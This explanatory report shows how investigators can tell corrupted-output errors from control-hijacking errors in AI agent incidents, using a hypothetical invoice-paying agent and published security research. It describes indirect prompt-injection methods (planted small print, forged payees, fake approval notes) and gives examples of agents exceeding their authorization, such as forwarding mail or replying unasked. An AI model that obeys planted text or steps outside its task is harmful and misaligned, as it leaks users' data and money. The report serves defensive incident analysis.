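# Telling Corrupted-Output Errors from Control-Hijacking Errors in AI Agent Incidents

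## What the two kinds of error are

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools, reads the results and continues until a task is done. People use agents to write software, compile research and buy things online. When an agent causes harm, two possible explanations come up early in the investigation. One is a corrupted-output error, in which the agent kept to its task but got something wrong, such as a figure or a name. The other is a control-hijacking error, in which something the agent read while working, such as an email or a web page, took over what it did next. Without some knowledge of how agents work, it is not obvious why separating the two would help an investigation.

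### The loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle at the centre of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model uses the user's request to build a prompt, which is the whole text the model receives. The model then produces either a final reply to the user or a tool call, which is a request to a program or service, such as to send an email or run a command. The model cannot run the call itself, so the surrounding program runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies to the user instead of making another call. One request can lead to hundreds of calls, and a coding agent's main output is often the files it changed along the way, with the final reply only reporting that it has finished.

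In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write the same cycle in symbols. In each round the agent picks an action, either *stop* or *call(t, x)*, where *t* is the tool and *x* is the arguments, the values passed to it. For a payment tool, *x* would hold the payee and the amount. The choice depends on the context, which consists of the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and the full history of calls and results. Each new turn joins the context, and in the usual design nothing leaves it, so a sentence that the agent reads in round one is still there in round four. Wen and colleagues measured how this affects planted instructions, using AgentDojo, a public test suite that simulates workplaces and a bank. In undefended runs of four rounds, the instructions succeeded about 61% of the time when the agent first met them in round one, 15% in round two, 6% in round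 three and never in round four. Part of that decline is probably because fewer rounds remain after a later encounter.

An agent needs credentials (passwords, keys or logged-in sessions) for the accounts it works with, or its calls will have no effect. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) counts such accounts, for instance a bank account, among an agent's tools. A bank that receives a well-formed payment order with valid credentials will normally execute it, whatever led the model to that payee or amount. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correct form from authorization, since a correctly formed call can still lack authorization for the task, the purpose or the recipient. Ordinary tool permissions determine whether an agent may use the mail tool, but not which messages it may send to whom.

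### One stream of text

Ingested content is anything the agent reads while working that its user or operator did not write as an instruction, such as web pages, emails, files and tool results. It enters the same prompt as the instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases. A programmer can pass a command and a customer's typed text to a database engine separately, so the engine never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the tokens before it, no matter who wrote them.

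In the system Bolin describes, each item in the initial prompt is labelled with a role that indicates how much weight its content should have, with the system's and developer's text above the user's. The model is supposed to treat text returned by a tool as information, not as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these labels. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages wrapped in different labels, so that the probes could learn only what the label contributes. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% under the correct label and still at 85% after the researchers relabelled everything as the user's words, so style outweighed the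 label. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least role confusion to 70% where they found the most.

### An agent that pays invoices

Imagine a company that has put an agent in charge of its suppliers' bills. A clerk in the finance department has given it one standing task, to pay the invoices that arrive by email. It holds credentials for the company's mailbox, where it can read and send, and for the company's bank account. An ordinary run goes like this:

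1. The agent calls the mail tool and receives a new message with an invoice attached.
2. It calls a document reader, which returns the text of the invoice, including the supplier's account number and a total of 1,400.
3. It calls the payment tool with that account number and that amount.
4. It reads the bank's confirmation and writes to the clerk that it has paid.

In the first faulty version, the supplier bills 1,400 and the agent pays it 14,000. The error may occur when the document reader turns the page into text, or later, when the model copies the figure into the payment call.

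Document readers do make this kind of mistake. In one case from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), the model GLM-OCR changed the total on a bill of lading, a shipping document, from 426,370.00 US dollars to 420,370.00, but copied the amount in words correctly. In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 configurations of document readers and vision models on 4,317 pages. The best dedicated reader scored 90.1 out of 100 and the best general vision model 85.7. Those scores also cover things like formatting and charts, so they do not show how often totals are wrong. But Doulcet and colleagues designed the scoring around the danger that a changed number in a financial table becomes a wrong fact in later steps.

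The overpayment is a corrupted-output error, a failure in which the agent keeps to its task but produces wrong content that a person or another system relies on. "Output" here includes more than the words an agent shows its user. In this case, the wrong content was in an argument of a payment call, and the bank relied on it.

In the second faulty version, the invoice is for 1,400 and the agent pays 1,400, but the sender has added a line in small print telling any software that processes the document to forward the contents of the mailbox to an outside address. The agent reads this line at step 2 along with the total. It next calls the mail tool and forwards the company's correspondence, although the task, "pay the invoices", did not require forwarding any mail. Then it pays the bill and accurately reports the payment. This is a control-hijacking error, a failure in which ingested content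 makes the agent take actions that its user's task did not call for.

Researchers test agents in very similar settings. *AutoDojo* (2026) traces a run in which the user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The file also contains a passage, disguised as a message from the user, that asks for a transfer to another account first. *GreyZone* (2026) describes a banking assistant that retrieves and pays registered invoices, where the planted text is in an invoice's note field.

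### Indirect prompt injection

The line in small print is an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions placed in content that an agent will read, so that the agent treats them as orders. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, among other systems. They wrote that, until then, people had assumed an attacker would type to the model directly. An indirect attacker puts text where the model will read it, without needing access to the model. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate for interview.

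*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, uses "agent hijacking" for the version of this attack that makes an agent take harmful actions. NIST staff attacked an agent running on a 2024 Anthropic model with five planted tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when they tried each attack 25 times. A model's output varies between runs, so the same invoice could be harmless on one run and make the agent empty the mailbox on the next. Newer models are also vulnerable. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, and every model was hijacked at least once. The contest shows that the attack is possible, but it doesn't measure how often it happens to a company paying its bills.

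### Where the line runs

Wen and colleagues' notation distinguishes the two errors better than asking whether the agent said something wrong or did something wrong, because in both versions of the invoice example the damage comes through a tool call. The misreading changed one argument, the amount, but left the sequence of calls as it should have been. The planted line added a tool call for a purpose unrelated to the task. In the overpayment, the agent garbled a correct figure from the invoice, whereas in the forwarding the invoice supplied the goal.

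These marks do not identify the kind of error in every case. Planted text can also change only an argument, as when the note in *GreyZone* redirects a payment to a different payee. This is outcome manipulation. An agent could conceivably forward the mailbox without any planted line, which would be an unprompted harmful action.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, object to describing prompt injection as instructions hidden in data. They give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The added statement contains no instruction, and the agent should rely on it if it is true but may have no way to tell whether it is. To test such cases, they wrote pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One version claimed that the email assistant already had authority to reply.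 The other made no such claim, though it might still say that an automated reply would be fine. The user had authorized the assistant only to read emails, so it should not have replied to any of them. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, replied to 54.0% of the emails with the claim and 49.8% of those without it.

The small gap between those two figures suggests that the false claim itself had little effect in this test and that the model was generally poor at staying within its task. The objection still matters for the definitions, because ingested content can influence an agent's actions without being phrased as an order. Control hijacking therefore covers any case where ingested content causes an action outside the task, which makes it broader than indirect prompt injection. Unlike NIST's definition of agent hijacking, this one does not require an attacker. If a harmless remark in an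 honest supplier's email set off an unwanted reply, an investigator could call that a control-hijacking error without proving bad intent.

### Incidents and hazards

Whether harm occurred is a separate matter from how it came about, and it has its own vocabulary. The most widely shared definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of them, where "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm may be

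- injury to people or their health,
- disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a violation of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights,
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and near misses count as hazards. Perset and Aranda classify financial harm and harm to an organisation's reputation as harm to property.

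By these definitions the overpayment is an incident, since the company is 12,600 short. If the bank had held the payment back because it exceeded a limit, the same misreading would have been a hazard. The forwarded mailbox is an incident if, say, it exposes employees' personal data in breach of privacy law or damages the company's reputation. If the outside address was dead and every message bounced, it is a hazard. Either kind of error can therefore be an incident or a hazard, and the OECD's wording does not distinguish between the two kinds. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) use the same definitions unchanged in a framework of 29 reporting criteria. They acknowledge that some regions may want further guidelines, for instance to collect information about causes.

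### What the investigator does with the answer

To find those causes, Ezell and colleagues look for system factors, in how developers trained and built the agent; contextual factors, in the task, the tools and the information it met; and cognitive errors, which are breakdowns in how the agent observes, understands, decides and acts. Each kind of cause points to corrective action by different people. Applied to the invoice agent, though, this scheme does not cleanly separate the two kinds of error. A blurred scan and a planted line are both contextual factors, and Ezell and colleagues' cognitive errors include failing to stay with the intended task as well as misreading a total. They warn that their categories overlap, and that sorting should help the search for remedies rather than hinder it.

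The two errors are worth separating because the investigator has to respond to them differently. After a misreading, the investigator compares past payments with the original invoices, looks for other bills that went through the same document reader, and asks the supplier for the money back. After a hijacking, the investigator tries to find out who sent the invoice, what else the agent did once the planted line was in its context, and what its credentials would have let it reach. The type of error also affects what to repair, whom to tell and how to record the case. The distinction is useful only if the evidence can show which error occurred. A bank statement alone can't show this, because a payment of 14,000 looks the same whether the agent misread the total or a planted line supplied the figure.

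## Choosing categories with the help of software security

An investigator needs to know the possible answers before showing whether the invoice agent misread a total or obeyed a planted line. People who study ordinary software have classified failures of this kind for decades, and several of their distinctions are close enough to the one between corrupted output and control hijacking to borrow from. These distinctions also suggest that two categories are too few.

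### Attacks on memory

Security researchers call data control data if it determines which instruction the processor carries out next, such as the address to return to when a subroutine finishes. Other data, such as a user's ID number or a file path, is non-control data. In the early 2000s, most attacks on memory overwrote control data to make the program jump to code of the attacker's choosing, and many defences aimed to prevent such jumps. *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2005) tested whether attackers could succeed without causing such a jump.

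Their simplest example is WU-FTPD, then one of the most widely used file-transfer servers. Unix systems identify each user by a number, and 0 belongs to root, the administrator, who can read and change anything. To set up a data connection the server briefly needs root's powers, so it takes them and then gives them up again:

```
seteuid(0);            // act as root
setsockopt( ... );     // the operation that needs root
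seteuid(pw->pw_uid);   // go back to acting as the user
```

Chen and colleagues logged in as an ordinary user, Alice, whose user ID was 109. They then sent a malformed command that exploited a known bug and overwrote the stored 109 with 0, the ID for root. When Alice next asked for a file, the server ran its usual code in the usual order, but the 0 made it act as root. Alice could then download the system's password file, add an entry with root's ID and upload it again, without the server ever running any code from the attacker.

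The other targets were web and remote-login servers. On the web server Null HTTPD, the researchers changed the setting for the folder from which the server may run programs, so that it pointed to the folder containing the system's command shell. On GHTTPD, another web server, they replaced a harmless web address with a forbidden one after the server had checked it. On a Telnet server, they replaced the name of the login program with the name of the shell. On an SSH server, they changed the flag that records whether a user has logged in, so the server opened a root session even though it had rejected the password. The SSH test was incomplete because they had not worked out a valid checksum for the malicious packet and made the server skip that check. A published attack on the same bug did calculate the checksum.

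### Why the split does not rank severity

Each of these attacks gave the intruder the same privileges as a control-data attack through the same bug. According to Chen and colleagues, monitors that compare a program's sequence of system calls with its normal pattern would probably have missed most of the attacks, since they did not depend on unusual calls. *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (Chong, 2025) describes how researchers later automated the construction of such attacks and then proved that the attacks can, in principle, carry out any computation. The attacks can also get past control-flow integrity, a commercially deployed defence that restricts a program to its permitted paths.

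An error within an agent's task can do as much damage as one that takes the agent outside it. A fraudster who changes the payee on an invoice for 50,000 does more harm than one who gets the agent to forward a single unimportant email. An investigator who labels the first case "only wrong data" and the second "a hijacking" could easily treat the wrong one as urgent.

The memory attacks show that the two kinds can be equally severe, not that they usually are. In the 2005 attacks, the corrupted data controlled privileges, so changing one number gave access to the whole machine. By contrast, changing a payee gives the fraudster one payment and doesn't let them read the company's mail.

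Chen and colleagues also found their attacks harder to build than the usual ones. They needed detailed knowledge of each program, and the bug had to take effect while the valuable data was in use. They failed against Sendmail, a mail server they knew less well. Attacking the invoice agent requires much less detailed knowledge, because anyone who has sent a bill knows that it contains an account number and that somebody will pay into that account.

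### The confused deputy

A program can also do harm by using its authority on behalf of the wrong person. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a company that sold computer time. Its compiler, which translated users' code into a form the machine could run, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

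Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from the company and some from the user, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. *Position* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) applies Hardy's term, "confused deputy", to web agents, which read strangers' text as they choose their next action, often while logged in as the user.

The compiler in Hardy's story did its ordinary job of writing debugging output to a named file, and only the name was wrong. By the standard of the memory attacks, this changed the program's data but not its steps. Hardy does not say that the user meant any harm. The confused deputy explains why a bank or a mail server carries out requests from an agent that is acting on a stranger's text. Because this explanation applies equally to a redirected payment and a forwarded mailbox, it only helps separate both from the misread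 total, where the agent used the company's authority for the company's own purpose and got the number wrong.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who study dependability (whether users can justifiably trust a system's service) have a vocabulary that covers both accidents and attacks. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set it out in 2004 in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the error's presumed cause. In these terms, a corrupted-output error is strictly a failure once the bank has received the wrong amount.

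When one system relies on another, the failure of the supplier becomes a fault for the customer. Applied to the overpayment, the chain runs as follows:

1. A smudge on the scan leads the document reader to register an extra zero.
2. The reader returns 14,000. This is the reader's failure and, for the agent, a fault that arrives from outside.
3. The agent's context now contains an error, although the agent has made no mistake of its own.
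4. The agent orders a payment of 14,000, and the failure reaches the bank.

An investigator who works through the chain has to identify which component failed first. Reporting that "the agent got the total wrong" would be misleading here, because the agent copied what it received.

Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish content failures, in which a system delivers the wrong information, from timing failures, in which it delivers too early or too late. Content failures include more than corrupted-output errors. An email that nobody asked for is also incorrect service, so the forwarded mailbox would probably count as a content failure too. Their classification of faults is more useful here. It separates malicious faults, which someone introduces to cause harm, from nonmalicious faults, which include honest mistakes, bad decisions and worn-out hardware. An attack from outside usually needs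 a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one do damage. When an agent is hijacked, the planted line is the external fault and the model's poor separation of instructions from data is the vulnerability.

An accident and an attacker can corrupt the same data with the same result, so a description of an incident needs to state both what went wrong and whether anyone meant harm. The 2005 study was partly motivated by earlier work in which random flips of single bits in memory caused servers to authenticate people wrongly.

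### Injection in the list of weaknesses

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a community-developed list of flaws in software and hardware, run by the research organization MITRE. Several entries concern injection, where a program builds a command or code from outside input without neutralizing the parts that change the meaning of that command or code. CWE-77 covers commands, CWE-94 covers code, and CWE-95 covers text passed to a function such as `eval`, which runs that text as code.

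MITRE's *CWE-1427* extends the family to language-model prompts and classes the weakness as a kind of command injection. Its example is a program that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. An attacker replaces an entry number with a request for a pirate-style poem about parrots, and the chatbot writes one, so the harm is only some silly text. The entry describes the consequences as "entirely contextual", since the same weakness could produce racial slurs in one product and let an attacker run code in another. An investigator therefore can't tell from the fact of an injection alone whether the result was wrong content or an unwanted action.

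The entry fits the invoice agent less well than its title suggests. According to a note, a different entry may be needed when a prompt includes third-party material that the product should not have trusted, as may occur with indirect prompt injection.

MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* also lists CWE-1426, for products that do not properly check a model's output against their security, content or privacy policy. A missing check would let through a forwarded mailbox as readily as a wrong total, so this entry covers both kinds of error, even though it looks like the counterpart for corrupted output. A note on the same list suggests that the distinction between "control" and "data" may be less deep than AI researchers think, because most CWE entries describe insecure behaviour, whatever produced it. Version 5.0 of the CWE, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced on 28 October,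 lets editors record that two weaknesses overlap and along which dimensions related ones differ. Describing agent incidents along several dimensions works better than sorting them into a single list of types.

### The same split in agents

Piet and colleagues explicitly apply the memory distinction to agents, describing two goals an attacker might have. In control-flow hijacking, the attacker makes the agent leave its task and follow arbitrary instructions, such as an instruction to wire money from the user's bank account. They compare this to controlling the input of Python's `eval`. In one of their examples, a user asks for a summary of product reviews, and instructions in a review lead the agent to add an item to the shopping cart. In outcome manipulation, the attacker changes the result of the task without changing the task. For example, a user wants a watch from a well-known brand, and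 a dishonest seller's text leads the agent to buy a copy from a less reputable brand. Piet and colleagues compare this to an attack that alters a value inside a program, which can change the path taken through existing branches but can't add new ones.

Piet and colleagues' threat model, the set of attackers and attacks they consider, includes only third-party attackers such as sellers, reviewers and advertisers. They assume that the website's owner and the model's provider are trustworthy. They also exclude ordinary misleading content that would deceive a person or a program without AI. Suppose a user wants the best noise-cancelling headphones under 200 dollars. The threat model includes a review that tells the model to ignore the budget and buy a pair for 2,000 dollars, but not fake praise for the second-best pair in the price range.

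Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, draw a different boundary, between planning integrity (protection against changes to the plan) and execution integrity (protection against attacker-controlled data in a valid plan). They point out that an attacker can corrupt an agent's data without any malicious instruction, so the agent may follow exactly the steps the user intended and still send a transfer to an account the attacker chose. In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from the company Acme and keep its details. The invoice contains both an instruction and the attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay the invoice from the day before. Even if the instruction has no effect, the stored account number can misdirect the payment.

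The two papers seem to disagree about a very common fraud. A criminal sends an invoice in a real supplier's name with the criminal's own account number on it, and the invoice contains no text addressed to a machine. A human clerk might pay it too, so by Piet and colleagues' rule it is probably ordinary deception. Girrens and Wang would call it an attack on execution integrity. Their wider boundary is more useful to an investigator, because the money has gone to a criminal in either case and whether a clerk would have been fooled is guesswork. Outcome manipulation is therefore best defined as planted content that changes a value or choice inside the user's task, such as a payee, without changing the task, whether or not the content includes an instruction. Piet and colleagues are right, however, that a model that ignored every planted instruction would still pay the forged invoice, so it is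 worth recording in the case file whether there was an instruction.

### A grid with two axes

This suggests two questions about an incident. The first is whether the agent produced wrong content within its task or took an action outside it. The second is whether someone planted the cause. The grid below combines the two questions, with examples from the invoice agent.

| | Wrong content inside the task | Action outside the task |
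|---|---|---|
| No attacker | The document reader turns 1,400 into 14,000, and the agent pays 14,000. | The agent sends the company's correspondence to an outside bookkeeping service to have some totals checked. Nobody asked for this and nothing it read suggested it. |
| Attacker | A forged invoice gives the fraudster's account number, and the agent pays 1,400 into it. | Small print in an invoice tells the agent to forward the mailbox, and the agent does so. |

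The terms "corrupted output" and "control hijacking" most easily fit the overpayment and the forwarded mailbox, respectively, and these two cases are in opposite corners. Investigators are likely to make mistakes with cases in the other two corners.

Paying the forged invoice is outcome manipulation. It is also, by definition, a corrupted-output error, because the agent kept to its task and the bank relied on a wrong account number. But a criminal caused the error and may have sent the same company other invoices. If the investigator treats it as a misreading, the company will ask the document reader's vendor for a correction and won't pursue the criminal.

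Sending the correspondence to a bookkeeping service is an unprompted harmful action, meaning that no attacker or ingested instruction caused it. It is neither a corrupted-output error nor a control-hijacking error. Without a category for such actions, an investigator who finds that mail went to the wrong recipient may keep searching the inbox for a planted instruction that never existed.

Control hijacking without an attacker also belongs in that cell, as when an honest supplier's remark sets off an unwanted email. Such cases are hard to distinguish from unprompted actions, because nearly everything an agent does follows from something it has read. Suppose a notice that the mailbox is almost full leads the agent to delete old mail. The notice contained no request, so "unprompted" seems the better description. An investigator could still call it hijacking, because ingested content caused an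 action outside the task, as the definition requires.

The two axes also call for different evidence. Comparing the agent's tool calls with its task will often be enough to choose the column on the first day. The row depends on where the content came from and why someone wrote it, which may take weeks to discover, so the incident file should allow "not known" as an entry. One invoice can also belong in two cells, because a single planted passage could both change the payee and have the mailbox forwarded. Wen and colleagues treat the manipulation of control flow and of data flow as nonexclusive. Classifying each harmful action is simpler than looking for one label for the whole incident.

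### The OWASP and Microsoft lists

Companies are more likely to encounter these categories in published lists of risks. The best-known lists come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, lists technical weaknesses, including identity and privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents. *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure*, in the newsletter safetymargins, applies the list to two cases. In the first, an attacker feeds false information into a customer-support database until the agent recommends a competitor's product. The article classifies this as memory poisoning. In the second, a customer exploits weak identity checks to obtain a large refund, which the article classifies as identity and privilege abuse.

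Both cases belong in the same cell of the grid because in each, an attacker got the agent to give a wrong answer or approval within its normal job. They fall under different OWASP entries because the attackers exploited different weaknesses. "Rogue agents" is the closest entry to unprompted harmful actions. The newsletter places deceptive and oversight-evading behaviour mainly under that entry and trust exploitation.

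OWASP's separate list for applications built on language models has entries closer to the original pair. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 version ranks prompt injection first, excessive agency third, and misinformation lower down. Misinformation resembles corrupted output, though an agent may pay the wrong amount without misinforming anyone. MITRE also uses "excessive agency" as an alternative name for running with more privileges than necessary. This condition makes either kind of error worse, so it has no cell on the grid.

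A risk can rank high on the list without being common in the records. SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* notes that prompt injection came first despite relatively few recorded incidents. Agent risks may be better documented. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) covers another OWASP report, which links nearly every category of agent risk to catalogued vulnerabilities, vendors' advisories or breach reports. These are security records, so a misread invoice would not normally appear in them.

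Help Net Security also describes an incident that falls outside the grid. In March 2026, a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a package that dozens of agent frameworks use to connect to models, was available for three hours and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. The backdoor could harm an agent's owner even if the agent never misread or obeyed anything. An investigator should therefore rule out ordinary malicious software like this before asking what the model did.

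Microsoft's security testers published their own taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025 and revised it a year later. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes seven additions. Two of them bear directly on the grid:

- *Goal hijacking* means that an attacker's instructions, which look like part of the legitimate task, redirect the agent's final goal without fully compromising the agent. This is control hijacking by an attacker, with the complication that the new goal resembles the old one.
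- *Session context contamination* means that an attacker introduces data early in a session that biases the agent's later reasoning, while no single step sets off a safety control. The result could be a wrong payee or an action outside the task, so it can fall in either column.

Microsoft based the revision on twelve months of red teaming, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Microsoft reports that attacks through external content succeeded most reliably. Perhaps because the revision is based on attacks, none of the seven additions describes a plain misreading. A company that used only these additions as its incident categories would have no category for its overpayment of 12,600.

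### Causes and events

A more basic objection is that incidents shouldn't be classified by "injection" or "hallucination" (a model's confident invention of false content) at all. The safetymargins newsletter bases this argument on how banks keep registers of their risks, and recommends recording each incident's cause, event and impact separately. Prompt injection is a cause. The event is what the agent did, such as making an unauthorized payment, and the impact is the resulting loss. A register that lists "prompt injection" as the risk hides the company's exposure, because a different cause could lead to the same event and the same loss.

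This is right for many purposes. The overpayment costs the company the same whatever caused it, and a limit on payments would catch it either way. The business manager who sets that limit does not need to know the cause.

The newsletter's own rules, however, do not fully separate cause from event. They distinguish "unauthorized execution" from "autonomous policy violation" by whether adversarial input redirected the agent. Forwarding a mailbox is therefore unauthorized execution if a planted line redirected the agent, and an autonomous policy violation if there was no such line. This rule is needed to keep the events mutually exclusive, which suggests that it is hard to describe what an agent did without mentioning what made it do so. The newsletter also requires a single primary event for each incident, which prevents double counting but loses information when one invoice has caused two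 kinds of harm.

The grid accommodates most of the objection because its columns describe events and its rows describe one aspect of the cause. The objection still applies to the term "control hijacking", which combines an event (an action outside the task) with a cause (something the agent read). An investigator can record "action outside the task" as soon as the tool calls show it, but should write "control hijacking" only after establishing that ingested content was responsible. Using that label earlier assumes the cause, which is the hardest part of the investigation to establish.

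### No fixed map of the agent's steps

The comparison with memory attacks depends on a control-flow graph, a map of a program's steps and the permitted moves between them. Anyone with the source code of WU-FTPD can draw its graph and determine whether an attack stayed within it, but most agents have no such graph.

An agent that runs the default loop has no such map, because whatever it reads helps determine its next call. Piet and colleagues provide one by having the agent commit to a complete plan before it reads untrusted content, as do Girrens and Wang.

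For most agents, then, the task has to serve as the map, but people word tasks loosely. "Pay the invoices" may or may not cover writing to a supplier to query a total, or paying a late fee that the supplier mentions in a covering note. Some tasks exclude almost nothing. Piet and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to read the user's emails and complete all the action items in them. This user lets whoever sends the emails choose the agent's goals, and a planted request has the same form as a genuine one. The question is then whether the user would have wanted the agent to carry out this sender's request, which is more about authorization than control flow.

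Even in ordinary software, data and control are not perfectly separate. The flag in the SSH server was data, but it decided whether the server opened a session. Chong describes attacks that chain many such changes to steer a program through a long series of steps without leaving its control-flow graph. Similarly, if the clerk has told the invoice agent to hold bills from new suppliers for approval, a fraudster could write "approved by finance" on one and get the agent to pay it at once. The agent's actions have changed, but it has taken a branch that the task provides for, so this is outcome manipulation.

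Investigators can reduce disagreement by writing down which tools, recipients and purposes the task covered before they study the run. The invoice agent's list would include reading the company's mail and the attached documents, paying suppliers, and reporting to the clerk. The clerk who set the task should check the list, because the clerk knows whether queries to suppliers were part of the job. Calls that are plainly off the list go in the right-hand column. If an agent was told to deal with whatever is in the inbox, the list may be too vague to sort its calls, and the column entry should then also be "not known".

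## How each kind of error comes to notice

An investigator can place an incident on the grid only after someone notices that something went wrong. At the company with the invoice agent, a bookkeeper would probably find the overpayment when comparing the bank statement with the suppliers' invoices, because the statement would show 14,000 where there should be 1,400. The accounts would not reveal the forwarded mailbox, because in that incident the agent paid the right supplier the right amount. Someone would have to see in the mail log that the agent had written to an address the company had never used, and question it.

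People usually discover wrong content by comparing it with a source they trust, and hijacking by noticing an action that the task does not explain or an instruction in something the agent read. But how an error was noticed is only weak evidence of its type. A payment ten times the usual size may set off a bank's fraud alarm even if the cause was a smudged invoice. A payment to a forger may first come to notice when the real supplier complains that it hasn't been paid.

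### Checking content against a source

References in scientific papers are a convenient test of this method, because public databases list much of the literature. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five checking tools on 104 references from three documents. They had first checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, such as wrong titles, mismatched authors and untraceable works. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, extracts each reference, compares its details with records in five databases, and has a language model search the web for the suspicious ones. It caught 32 of the 33 bad references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged fewer good references (20) but missed 15 bad ones. Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' mistakes to badly extracted text, incomplete records and gaps in the databases, and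 they advise checking every flagged reference by hand.

A company's ledger is a better check, since every supplier's bill should be on file. But the bookkeeper has to look at the original bill. If the accounting system imported its totals from the same document reader as the agent, both records would show the same wrong total of 14,000 and the accounts would reconcile.

How soon someone complains about a wrong payment depends on who loses money. A supplier who is owed 14,000 and receives 1,400 will write within weeks, but a supplier who is overpaid has less reason to report the error quickly.

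### Asking the model again

Often there is no source to check an answer against, so some detectors test whether the model answers consistently. Semantic entropy is a widely used measure of this. The detector asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's word choice, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ. It is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread across groups. A high value marks the answer as suspect.

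This works only if the model's errors vary. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had four models answer a large set of quiz and science questions, drawing 15 extra answers to each question. They measured semantic entropy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that the model repeated every time.

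Models often repeat the same wrong answer when asked a question several times. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) describe a model that answered "baseball" all three times it was asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, when the right answer is football. Across four models and three sets of questions, errors in which at least two of three answers agreed made up between 16% and 77% of all hallucinations. Agreement checks miss these errors partly by definition, as Darshan and colleagues acknowledge, because they sorted the errors by agreement. With measures that did not reuse the sorting, they found a smaller gap in detectability in the same direction.

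Checking an answer with a second model works better than asking the same model again. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one wrong answer. For the invoice agent, the check has to compare the document reader's output with another reader's version of the original page. Once the first reader has returned 14,000, any model that works from that text will probably give 14,000 every time.

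Results on tool calls are mixed. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including one that required models to produce tool calls. On that dataset, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.60 and 0.63 for two Llama models. SAPLMA, a probe trained to recognize false statements from a model's internal activations, scored 0.86 to 0.93 across four models. However, the probe needs labelled training examples, and a company that rents a closed model cannot see its activations.

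Another option is to give the record of a whole run to a language model and ask whether it contains an error. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting mistakes in real agent runs, including invented premises, wrong tool arguments and misread results, and asking 14 models to judge the altered and unaltered runs. The best accuracy was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese, compared with 50% for guessing. On ordinary factual text, the best model scored about 85%. When a run contained an error, the best model found the first wrong step 76% of the time in English. At these rates, a model's verdict is little more than a reason to inspect the run, though the models tested date from spring 2026 or earlier and newer ones may do better.

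### Actions and text that do not fit the task

The list of tools, recipients and purposes that the clerk approved can also be used to trigger alerts. A rule that flags every email to an unfamiliar address would have caught the forwarded mailbox, however the attacker had worded the planted line. It would also flag the agent's first legitimate email to each new supplier. The rule cannot show whether the planted line caused the call, because that requires a causal test.

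Many commercial and open detectors instead examine what the agent reads. A small classifier scores each tool result from 0 to 1 before the agent reads it. If the score exceeds a threshold, the surrounding software withholds the text or stops the task.

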